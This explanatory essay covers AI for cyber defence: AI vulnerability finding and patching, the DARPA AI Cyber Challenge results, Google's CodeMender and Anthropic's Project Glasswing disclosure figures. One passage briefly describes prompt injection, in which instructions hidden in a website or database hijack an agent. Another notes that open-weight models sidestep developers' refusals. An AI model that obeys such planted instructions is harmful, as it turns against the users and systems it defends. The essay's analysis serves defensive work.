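# AI for cyber defence and why competition may push it aside

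## What AI can do for cyber defence, and why it might be neglected

Cyber defence means protecting computers, networks and data from break-ins, theft and sabotage. Defenders mostly do two jobs. They find and repair weaknesses in software before anyone exploits them, and they watch running systems for intruders, shut them out and undo the damage. Both jobs take a lot of skilled labour, and AI can now do parts of each. Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2021 that this use of AI deserves far more work than it gets. A related worry is that competition between AI companies, between states or in ordinary business will divert money and attention to attack or to faster products.

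A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects a system only after someone installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not yet issued a patch. Remediation is the whole process of making systems safe once a vulnerability is found, from checking and reporting the flaw to repairing it and installing the fix. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as scanning a network or changing a setting.

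### One vulnerability, from discovery to installed patch

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a real vulnerability from 2022 in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. A Ruby program runs in two stages: a compiler translates it into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine executes them. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments (input values) to a function individually, but must pack 15 or more into a single list. In one unusual kind of assignment, the compiler used a threshold of 14 where it should have used 13, so 15 arguments went through unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

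The standard automatic method for finding vulnerabilities is fuzzing, which means feeding a program strange inputs until it crashes. Beyond that, discovery has depended on specialists who know the target. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents could use a single iterative workflow across Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, the core of Apple's operating systems, device firmware and web applications. That matters because human expertise transfers poorly, and someone who is good at kernels may be no use on web applications.

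An attacker may or may not be able to use a crash, and the surest way to find out is to write an exploit, which has long been slow manual work. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) points out that building an exploit is hard, but checking whether one works is usually easy and gives a clear answer. This makes the task well suited to AI, because an agent can try repeatedly without a human judging each attempt.

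Vulnerability reports for open-source software go to the maintainer, who looks after the code and is often unpaid. So far, AI has added to this person's work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes language models producing plausible but wrong vulnerability reports in seconds, while experts spend hours or days reviewing them. Reports made in good faith can also overwhelm people. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a study of the European Union's product security law, argues that a cheap tool that is right one time in five will still overwhelm a human handling process if it runs continuously. It also finds that the usual scores for deciding what to repair first are getting worse at predicting which vulnerabilities attackers will use. AI could do some of this sorting by trying to reproduce each reported crash and discarding the reports that fail, but the sorting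 has to be more reliable than the reports.

The next step is writing the patch, and the mruby case shows how this can go wrong. The human developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. An AI agent, given the same vulnerability, added a check where the crash occurred in the virtual machine. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments in the same way remained vulnerable. And if the first argument was a genuine list, the program passed the check and silently carried on with the wrong data.

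Shen and colleagues tested how common this is. They built 213 repair tasks from 32 real projects and gave them to 11 agents, including the three best from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities. The simplest test of a patch is to rerun the one input that caused the crash, and the top three agents in the study passed it more than 97% of the time. Their pass rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the test used many crashing inputs, and to about half when the patched program also had to behave correctly on ordinary inputs. Sixty-seven of the tasks went unsolved. On an older set of public vulnerabilities, a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own patches, which suggests that the models were partly recalling answers from their training data.

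The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose cause lies away from the visible crash, so "about half" probably understates performance on routine ones. The gap between 97% and half is the more useful finding, because it shows that anyone who judges AI repair by whether the crash stops will greatly overestimate how well it works.

Installing the patch is the last step and, for many systems, the slowest. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman lists reasons why known patches go unused: the security staff have forgotten the machine exists, the manufacturer has gone out of business, a regulator must approve changes to a medical device, or one update forces several others that all need testing. He cites a report from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend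 themselves. CISA sometimes needs a subpoena to learn who owns a vulnerable system, and most of the problems it detects are still unfixed at the end of the year in which it finds them. AI could search for unpatched machines and test updates before they go live, but that would not bring back a manufacturer that has gone out of business.

The steps happen in sequence, so the slowest one limits the whole process. If an organisation learns of 100 vulnerabilities a week and can deal with 60, its backlog grows by 40 every week, and a better discovery tool only makes it grow faster. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulates this problem in a company's linked systems. It also assumes that staff sort reports less well when overloaded and that attackers need less and less time to turn a known vulnerability into an exploit. Faster discovery alone did not protect the simulated company. Its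 security depended on how fast it could repair vulnerabilities, how well it chose which to repair first, and how interdependent its systems were. A simulation proves little about any real company, but the result is consistent with Project Glasswing, where AI found thousands of vulnerabilities and few were repaired.

### One intrusion, from detection to recovery

Suppose an attacker logs in with an employee's password. There may be no vulnerability to patch, so the defender has to notice that someone other than the employee is using the account.

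Software can learn how each employee normally behaves and flag departures from it, but it raises so many alerts that analysts never look at most of them. According to Ciocarlie and colleagues, even organisations of modest size generate tens of thousands of alerts a week, from event streams that can reach hundreds of millions of records a day. An agent that could read each alert in context (this person's job, this week's project, the files in question) and explain why it looks wrong would help a great deal, because an alert is much less useful when someone reads it hours late.

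Attackers adapt to this kind of monitoring. Newman notes that US agencies investigating Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain footholds in American infrastructure, thought the intruders might have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to trigger alarms. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warn that attackers can also manipulate the patterns that machine learning systems rely on, and that hardening a system against this often makes it less accurate.

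Once an alert looks real, investigators need to know how the attacker got in and what they touched. One technique is to record which process opened which file or connection and store these events as a graph. Investigators can trace the graph backwards from the alert to find the point of entry, and forwards to see what the attacker reached. The graphs are huge, so organisations tend to use the method only for their most serious incidents. AI agents that could read the graphs might make the method routine.

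The last steps are containment and recovery, which involve cutting off the account, isolating machines, restoring data and closing the way in. Letting software act alone makes this faster. But Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that a repair that keeps a program running in a corrupted state can be worse than a crash, for instance if it lets the attacker past an authorisation check. An agent that can change settings is also a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a website or database that it reads.

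The evidence for this half of defence is weaker than the evidence for repair, where PatchBench scored agents on real code. The sixteen case studies in *Rising From the Ashes* are arguments about what agents could do for defenders, and none is based on trials on live networks.

### Tools that work for both sides

Many of these tools are dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders can both use them. Attackers can run the same programs that defenders use to find vulnerabilities, and an exploit written to show a maintainer that a report deserves attention can also be used in an attack. Intrusion detectors are of little use to attackers, except for practising how to evade them.

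Attackers and defenders do not gain equally from the same tool. An attacker needs one working vulnerability on one neglected machine, while the defender has to deal with every vulnerability on every machine. Analysts define the offence–defence balance as how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from the view that attackers have historically had the structural advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages for defenders, who design the terrain, can watch their own networks and outnumber the attackers. It says defenders are also at a disadvantage because attackers choose the target and the moment, and because defence requires reliability and comes with more bureaucracy. Newman adds that a defender often holds the source code, and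 so ought to be able to find a vulnerability first.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that skilled labour used to be so scarce that criminals kept tailored attacks for valuable targets. AI weakens the protection this scarcity gave everyone else, because an agent can try thousands of targets and profit from a small success rate. Developers train their models to refuse such work, but refusals do not stop someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without supervision. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must build offensive skill themselves.

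Neglect of AI for cyber defence is hard to measure because the same tools can serve defence or attack. Spending on automated vulnerability discovery, for example, may support either, depending on what the buyer does with the results.

### Where the worry comes from

The case for treating AI for cyber defence as a safety problem goes back to Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They expected machine learning (ML) to make attacks cheaper, saw "very little research" on deep learning for security, and urged researchers to stick to clearly defensive techniques. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) developed the idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, as did Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) in a longer paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Both pieces are about existential risk, the risk of permanently cutting short humanity's potential, so their reasons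 differ from those a bank's security chief would give.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give three reasons why cyber defence matters for AI safety. First, powerful AI systems will sit on ordinary computers, and if thieves can copy them, dangerous systems will spread. Second, an AI system that outsiders can hack is unsafe however well its makers designed its goals, since the hackers can redirect it. Third, large automated attacks on power grids and other infrastructure could bring great powers into conflict, which would drive them to build worse weapons, including AI weapons. The first two arguments are direct, and very good security at a handful of AI companies would be enough to address them. The third depends on several things happening in turn, and it is the only one that gives a reason to defend society at large.

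The agenda covered threat detectors but excluded automated penetration testers, which are programs that break into a system to show its owner how. In practice, this distinction was already unclear. The 2021 paper suggests using ML to find software vulnerabilities and to generate unexpected inputs for programs, and the 2022 post lists automatic discovery and patching of vulnerabilities among existing work in the area. Attackers could use the discovery tools too. Zhuo and colleagues reject the exclusion outright because, they argue, it leaves defenders as the only party without the skill to break into systems.

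Woodside and Hendrycks scored each research area from one to three dots. Cyber defence got only two for importance, because reckless actors might build dangerous systems themselves even if they could not steal them. It got three for neglectedness, and the only reason given was that security researchers were short of computing power. It also got three for tractability, because it applied existing methods and did not necessarily need new fundamental research. In the corresponding table by Hendrycks and Mazeika, it is the only one of twelve areas with full marks for tractability. These scores were judgements made without counting researchers or budgets, and Hendrycks and Mazeika call their values "rough estimates" that were likely to change. A shortage of computing power is also weak evidence of neglect, since well-funded fields run short of it too.

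The post also listed criticisms, which its authors did not necessarily share:

- Funders should explore the area before making large commitments.
- The work does good only if funders strongly discourage research that builds new attack capabilities.
- It assumes that AI systems are much less safe in the wrong hands, when they may be about equally safe or unsafe in anyone's.
- If nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, then a third world war is not either, and better security in general is beside the point, although protecting particular models might still matter.

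The warning about attack research has held up best, because few of the tools turned out to be purely defensive. The last two criticisms matter only to someone whose sole concern is existential risk, since a cyberattack that cuts a hospital off from its records does harm even if it poses no existential risk.

None of this shows that competition will push cyber defence aside. The closest thing to a source for that claim would be *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which has a chapter on AI races and names AI for cyber defence as one of six responses to them. The three-sentence passage says that AI could make attacks less likely to succeed, for example by spotting intruders or abnormal software behaviour, and that this would reduce the risks of AI-powered cyberwarfare. The passage doesn't discuss whether defence is short of money or whether a race would make it so.

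The worry that competition may push cyber defence aside is an inference from two claims. The first, made in the 2021 paper, is that competition may press companies and regulators to give safety a lower priority. The paper's example is Boeing, which rushed the 737 MAX to keep up with rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people. The second claim is that cyber defence is part of safety. Together they suggest that defence will suffer as other safety work does. This inference is weak where it treats cyber defence like other safety work, because cyber defence very often protects the buyer, while much of AI safety protects people other than those who pay for it.

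### Who competes, and how defence could lose

AI developers, states and companies face competitive pressure when falling behind rivals would hurt them, which leads them to cut whatever does not help them keep up. This pressure affects each of them differently.

AI developers race to release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Newman recommends holding back a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities until defenders have used it privately and installed the resulting patches. One way to do this is staged access, which gives the model to vetted defenders before, or instead of, the public. A developer that waits gives up sales, which rivals that don't wait can take.

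States compete for military and intelligence advantage. A government that learns of a zero-day can have it fixed or keep it for its own use, and the same experts can often work on either attack or defence. Rivalry also creates time pressure. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China either already has frontier cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

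Ordinary companies compete on price, features and speed, and customers can rarely tell which product is more secure. Much of the harm from a breach falls on third parties, as when a firm loses its customers' data and the customers suffer identity theft. Newman cites this as a reason why firms treat security as a low priority.

Cyber defence can also be neglected in different ways, and more of one resource does not make up for a lack of another. Defenders may lack money. They may lack access to the best models and the computing power to run them, for example if other customers get a capable model first. Or they may have both money and access but leave alerts unread and patches uninstalled, which budget figures would not show.

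Weak cyber defence can have causes other than competition. A town's water utility usually has no rival, but it may still run unpatched software because it has only one technician. Blaming competition requires evidence that someone chose speed or attack over defence because a rival was gaining ground, or would have done so otherwise.

There is a good argument that competition encourages the use of AI for cyber defence. Newman puts plausible estimates of spending on security products in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year, excluding in-house spending. Vendors compete for that money, and a vendor whose AI catches more intruders can advertise that. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) went as far as to say that AI offers the best chance of giving defenders a decisive advantage. Google sells security services, so this is weak evidence that the forecast is right but decent evidence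 that a large AI developer sees defence as a business. More generally, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which treats racing as a collective-action problem, warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

The market argument is strongest where the buyer bears the loss and can judge the product, as a large bank roughly can. It is weaker for unpaid software maintainers, who have no budget, and for companies whose customers would bear the losses from a breach. Rivalry between states could encourage either attack or defence. Fear of China is a reason to build better attacks, and CSIS cites it as a reason to speed up defence.

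## The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

In August 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which it ran with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Teams had to build software that would find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source programs without human help. Repair needed more encouragement than discovery. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found that AI had advanced threat detection, but that defenders did not yet widely use it to sort and repair vulnerabilities. They also found that AI had influenced attack more than defence.

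In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), automated systems attacked each other's programs as well as defending their own. In AIxCC, each team worked separately on software the organisers supplied, and no team attacked another.

### Prizes, rules and points

DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Forty-two teams entered. Openwall (2024), an open-source security project, reported that the top seven teams in the August 2024 semifinal won $2 million each. Those seven went on to the final, where the prizes for the top three were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Teams could collect their prize money only if they agreed to release their systems.

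The AI companies supplied models and advice. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, Kim, Han and colleagues write that Anthropic's standard cap on how fast a customer can use its models was too low for the contest, so the organisers negotiated one more than four times higher.

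For the scored final, each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not intervene once they had deployed their systems, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching software. The systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. Tasks covering a whole program had a 12-hour deadline, while those covering only a recent change to a program had a six-hour deadline. The organisers drew the programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and planted 63 vulnerabilities in them.

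*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by organisers and finalists, describes the scoring. A team earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a vulnerability was real, and up to 6 for a patch that removed it and left the program working. The organisers also sent teams warnings from code-checking tools, some of them false, and a team earned at most 1 point for correctly judging whether a warning was real. Linking the proof, patch and warning for the same vulnerability could earn 7 more points, and a wrong link could lose as many. These weights reflected how much developer time each kind of submission would save or waste.

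Scores also depended on speed and accuracy. A last-minute proof or patch earned half as many points as an immediate one. A team lost almost none of its points for a task if 90% of its submissions were correct, but lost 13% of them if only 40% were. After the semifinal, the organisers changed the rules to favour repair even more. Until then, a team had to prove a vulnerability itself before its patch could score, which hurt teams that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested patches against the proofs from all the teams.

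### One vulnerability through the winning system

The winner, Team Atlanta, brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities to build a system called Atlantis. For the final, the organisers planted five vulnerabilities in one of the programs, shadowsocks-libev, a small tool for encrypted internet connections. All five were in one long function that reads JSON, a common text format for settings, and each let the function run past the end of a block of memory.

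Atlantis first compiles a program like this in several versions. Some versions contain extra checks that stop the program as soon as it reads or writes memory outside a block. Without these checks, the overflow might cause damage without being noticed. At this stage Atlantis also locates the program's harnesses. A harness is a small piece of code that passes an input to one part of a program, so that a fuzzer can test that part directly.

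Several fuzzers then run side by side. Each keeps the inputs that reached new code, alters them and tries again, and the fuzzers share their most useful inputs. Two code analysis components help to guide them. One works out which functions lead to a suspicious line and directs the fuzzing there. The other treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that would satisfy a particular condition in the code. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, attribute only 1.7% of Atlantis's results to this second technique.

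Random bytes rarely make valid JSON, so the function would reject most of them. The language model can read the source code, work out the expected format and write short Python programs that generate suitable inputs. Other agents in Atlantis look for suspicious code and try to construct a crashing input directly. The shadowsocks vulnerabilities were fairly easy to find even without this help, because the organisers meant them to test repair. The models made more difference with other vulnerabilities. In laboratory runs by Zhang and colleagues, six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 planted vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing missed, including some that needed a valid PDF or compressed data to trigger.

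When an input causes a crash, Atlantis runs it again in a copy of the organisers' environment. If the task concerns a recent change, Atlantis also checks that the same input does not crash the older version. It then compares the chain of function calls behind the crash with earlier ones and discards repeats. The logs from the final show 1,003 candidate proofs, of which 118 passed verification. The five shadowsocks vulnerabilities differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function mistook them for one.

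Atlantis sends the proof and the crash report to eight patching agents with different designs, and stops when one produces a valid patch. An agent typically reads the report, looks up the functions involved and proposes an edit. The right edit here is a boundary check, which compares the position in memory with the length of the block before going further. Atlantis rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's own tests. A language model also judges whether the patch deals with the cause. Atlantis then submits the patch with the proof.

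Some bad patches passed even this chain of tests. Zhang and colleagues later ran one of Atlantis's patching agents, and Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code, on all 63 planted vulnerabilities. One patch for the shadowsocks function passed every automatic test but contained a stray instruction that made part of the text-encoding code unreachable. Of the patches that passed the tests, human reviewers rejected 46% of the Atlantis agent's and 38% of Claude Code's. PatchBench measured the same weakness, which appeared here even when the tests included the project's own. The complete systems did better in the contest, where the two leading teams had error rates of 16% and 21%.

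In the shadowsocks case, three teams unexpectedly repaired some of the five vulnerabilities without having found them, because their agents recognised the repeated mistake and corrected every instance.

### The August 2025 final

Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Some accounts report lower percentages because DARPA first gave the number planted as 70. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

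| Team | Points for discovery | Points for repair | Final score | Spending on computing and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
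| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the spending from Kim and colleagues. Final scores also include verdicts, links and penalties.

The scoring affected the final rankings. 42-b3yond-6ug was second best at discovery but finished sixth because it lost most of its repair points to an error in its submission software. Theori would have come second on raw points, but the accuracy penalty dropped it to third, which cost it $1.5 million. Fewer than a third of its patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks.

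Much of the rest depended on which systems kept running, so the ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas about AI. One task, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems partway through. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system which reliably combined plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

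DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report vulnerabilities and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. I would not read the $152 as the price of a repair, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, verdict or linked report as a task. At that average, the total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,400 successes, yet the teams' separate tallies of vulnerabilities found add up to only about 200, so many of the successes must have been repeats. Team Atlanta's own figures give a better estimate. It spent $103,300 and 41 of its patches passed verification, which is about $2,500 per patch, including discovery. That is still cheap for specialist work, though it leaves out two years of development.

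The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches, all for Java programs and none for C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that a security firm, Ada Logics, checked the candidates before contacting any maintainers and reproduced 27. Some did not count as security problems under their projects' own rules, and maintainers had already fixed others. OSS-Fuzz had earlier reported one of the 27, but the project had not fixed it.

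### What became of the systems

DARPA published four of the seven systems on the day it announced the winners, and the other three later. Chin and colleagues, some of them from Team Atlanta, examined the code more than half a year later and found all seven "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed over 20 cloud machines and depended on a competition environment that no longer existed. Some teams had tried to avoid such problems. Trail of Bits, for example, released a version of its system that runs on an ordinary laptop (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025).

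Chin and colleagues adapted three parts of Atlantis to run on a single machine, spending between one and about four working days on each. With a budget of $50 for language models per project, the adapted system found 10 new vulnerabilities in eight projects. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three, and six reports had received no reply. The contest had required teams to release their code but gave no points for making it possible for outsiders to run.

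DARPA added $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed vulnerabilities in important real-world software, up to $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this round in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, and the rest went unclaimed.

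Several teams have kept looking for vulnerabilities since the competition. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, from the team that came fourth, lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and 36 have been patched. Woeste reports 25 vulnerabilities found by Team Atlanta, of which nine were fixed and eight more had fixes in progress. These rates are respectable for reports to volunteers, and better than Project Glasswing's, but the numbers are small and mostly come from the teams themselves.

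Uptake has been much slower among companies that run power, water and other infrastructure. Theori, which now sells its system commercially, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some companies did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their human staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Offering a tool for free did little to change their minds. These obstacles don't look like competitive pressure, since the operators were not sacrificing defence to keep up with a rival. The best result with infrastructure so far is a project on medical devices by Trail of Bits and the US health department.

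In June 2026, Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI on the same problem, assigning dozens of engineers to use OpenAI's models on open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. The contest's ideal was a system that ran without human help, but this project relied on engineers, largely to spare maintainers the work of sorting reports.

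### CodeMender and automatic patches from Google

Google DeepMind announced its own patch-writing agent, CodeMender, two months after the final. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, some in programs of up to 4.5 million lines. The agent uses a debugger, a code search tool and fuzzing to look for the cause of a crash before it writes a patch. In one example, the crash report indicated a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. A second model compares the old code with the new and flags changes in behaviour. Human researchers reviewed every patch before Google submitted it.

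CodeMender can also rewrite code that has no known vulnerability. Google used it on parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited an overflow to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. CodeMender added annotations that make the compiler insert boundary checks. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made that vulnerability, and most other overflows in the annotated code, impossible to exploit. This is potentially more useful than patching overflows one at a time, because defenders don't have to find each one before attackers do.

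In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory vulnerability in an enrolled C or C++ project, it can now attach a tested patch to the report. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google engineers still review the patches for now, and that Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. It does not report how many patches maintainers have accepted. Google also sells CodeMender to businesses as a managed service (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*).

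Human review is needed because automated tests miss some faulty patches. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) cites a check of 630 AI-written patches by the OSS-CRS team, which found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed all automated tests. Picking the best patch from several systems reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### How far prizes can steer competition

AIxCC is good evidence that a funder can direct competition towards repairing vulnerabilities. Security researchers already had plenty of reasons to build better tools for finding them. DARPA made a patch worth three times as much as a proof of a vulnerability and penalised bad patches, and the competition produced seven systems that could both prove and patch vulnerabilities. Teams also wrote software solely to bundle patches and proofs in the way that scored best.

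The prizes' contribution to the improvement is harder to measure, because language models got much better between the semifinal and the final, and the two rounds used different tasks. Laboratory runs by Zhang and colleagues offer a rough comparison. Claude Code, which no DARPA prize had paid for, correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities when given a proof of each. Adding the Atlantis agent brought the total to 36. The contest systems repaired 16 that neither could, so the specialised work did add something, but an ordinary commercial product could fix about half of the vulnerabilities. CodeMender is further evidence of commercial progress without the prizes, since Google began building it months before the final with no prize to win. Google had, however, been a partner in the contest.

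The contest also shows how closely teams design their systems around the scoring rules. Only one team used an open-source language model that it had trained further itself. Such models would be cheaper for volunteers to run, but commercial models were a safer way to score points. The scoring software did not require reports that people could read, so the teams had to rework their systems after the contest to produce them.

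The tasks were easier than real-world work. Organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on past cases. A few were artificial back doors labelled "flag", and the repair was to delete them. All the software was open source and written in C or Java, and the organisers left five projects out of the scoring because they had no harness. Much industrial equipment runs on code whose source only the manufacturer can see. For this reason, Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to analyse medical devices.

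A bigger limit is that the contest ended once a patch was written. The planted vulnerabilities existed only in the organisers' copies, so users had nothing to install, and a team could win $4 million without making any hospital safer. Patches for the real vulnerabilities could be installed, but no points depended on whether a maintainer accepted the patch or a user updated. DARPA's follow-up money partly addressed this, because the agency tracked how the teams worked with maintainers. But the money was about 5% of the original prize fund, and it still paid for work on the software, not for installing the repaired version on the machines that run it.

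## Project Glasswing: thousands of vulnerabilities found, few repaired

Project Glasswing began eight months after the AIxCC final and ran into trouble getting patches accepted and installed, steps the contest had left out. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. The defenders were to find and repair vulnerabilities in widely used software before attackers had an equally good model.

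Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the early finds. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement.

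### Members and money

Eleven organisations joined at the start: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors mostly missing from the first group. In October Anthropic announced that members would move into a broader access scheme for security professionals.

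Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. It gave $2.5 million of the donations to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two Linux Foundation efforts to make open-source software safer, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects.

The 25-to-1 ratio of credits to donations exaggerates the difference in what Anthropic gave up, because credits for free use of the model are valued at the price a customer would pay, and providing that use presumably costs Anthropic less. Members can also spend credits on repair, and by June many were using the model to write patches. But unlike donations, credits cannot pay a volunteer to review someone else's patch.

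### The count in May

The members mostly searched their own software. The initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades for how much damage an attacker could do. It does not give the number they had repaired.

The open-source figures are much more detailed. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published how many findings reached each stage.

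| Stage | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November | High or critical only, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,900 | 6,376 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 530 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | not given |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 75 |

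The first column comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, the second from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), and the third from the May update.

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability the model produced, before anyone had checked it. Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking, concentrating on candidates the model had rated high or critical. About 91% of the ones they checked were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were confirmed as high or critical. Aspen Digital, a policy programme at the Aspen Institute, puts the number of confirmed high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 1,587, which is about 45% too high.

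The numbers in a column do not always form a strict sequence, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a check. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these. They are included in the 1,596 reports but not necessarily among the 1,900 checked candidates. Of the 530 serious vulnerabilities reported, 175 were rated serious by the model alone.

Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the serious vulnerabilities reported to them and 6% of all those reported. Dividing the 75 serious patches by the 23,019 candidates to get 0.3% is misleading, because the candidates were of every severity and no maintainer had seen most of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard at the time as giving 281 as the number of projects with reported vulnerabilities, but Help Net Security reported it as the number of projects Anthropic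 had pointed the model at.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the usual 90 days that finders allow before they publish a vulnerability. Some maintainers had probably fixed vulnerabilities without announcing it. And the people who do this work were already overloaded.

### The count in November

The first reason, that May was too early to count patches, does not fully explain the low count. Every report sent by 22 May was more than 90 days old by late August, and the dashboard's November update recorded 629 patches. Even if all of those patches had been for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch, though some of the unchecked ones were surely mistaken and needed none.

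In the 23 weeks between the two counts, the models produced about 640 new candidates a week. Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 150 a week, and maintainers released about 23 patches a week. The share of reported vulnerabilities with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports by May and 71% by November. The drop may mean that they were falling behind, or only that many reports were recent.

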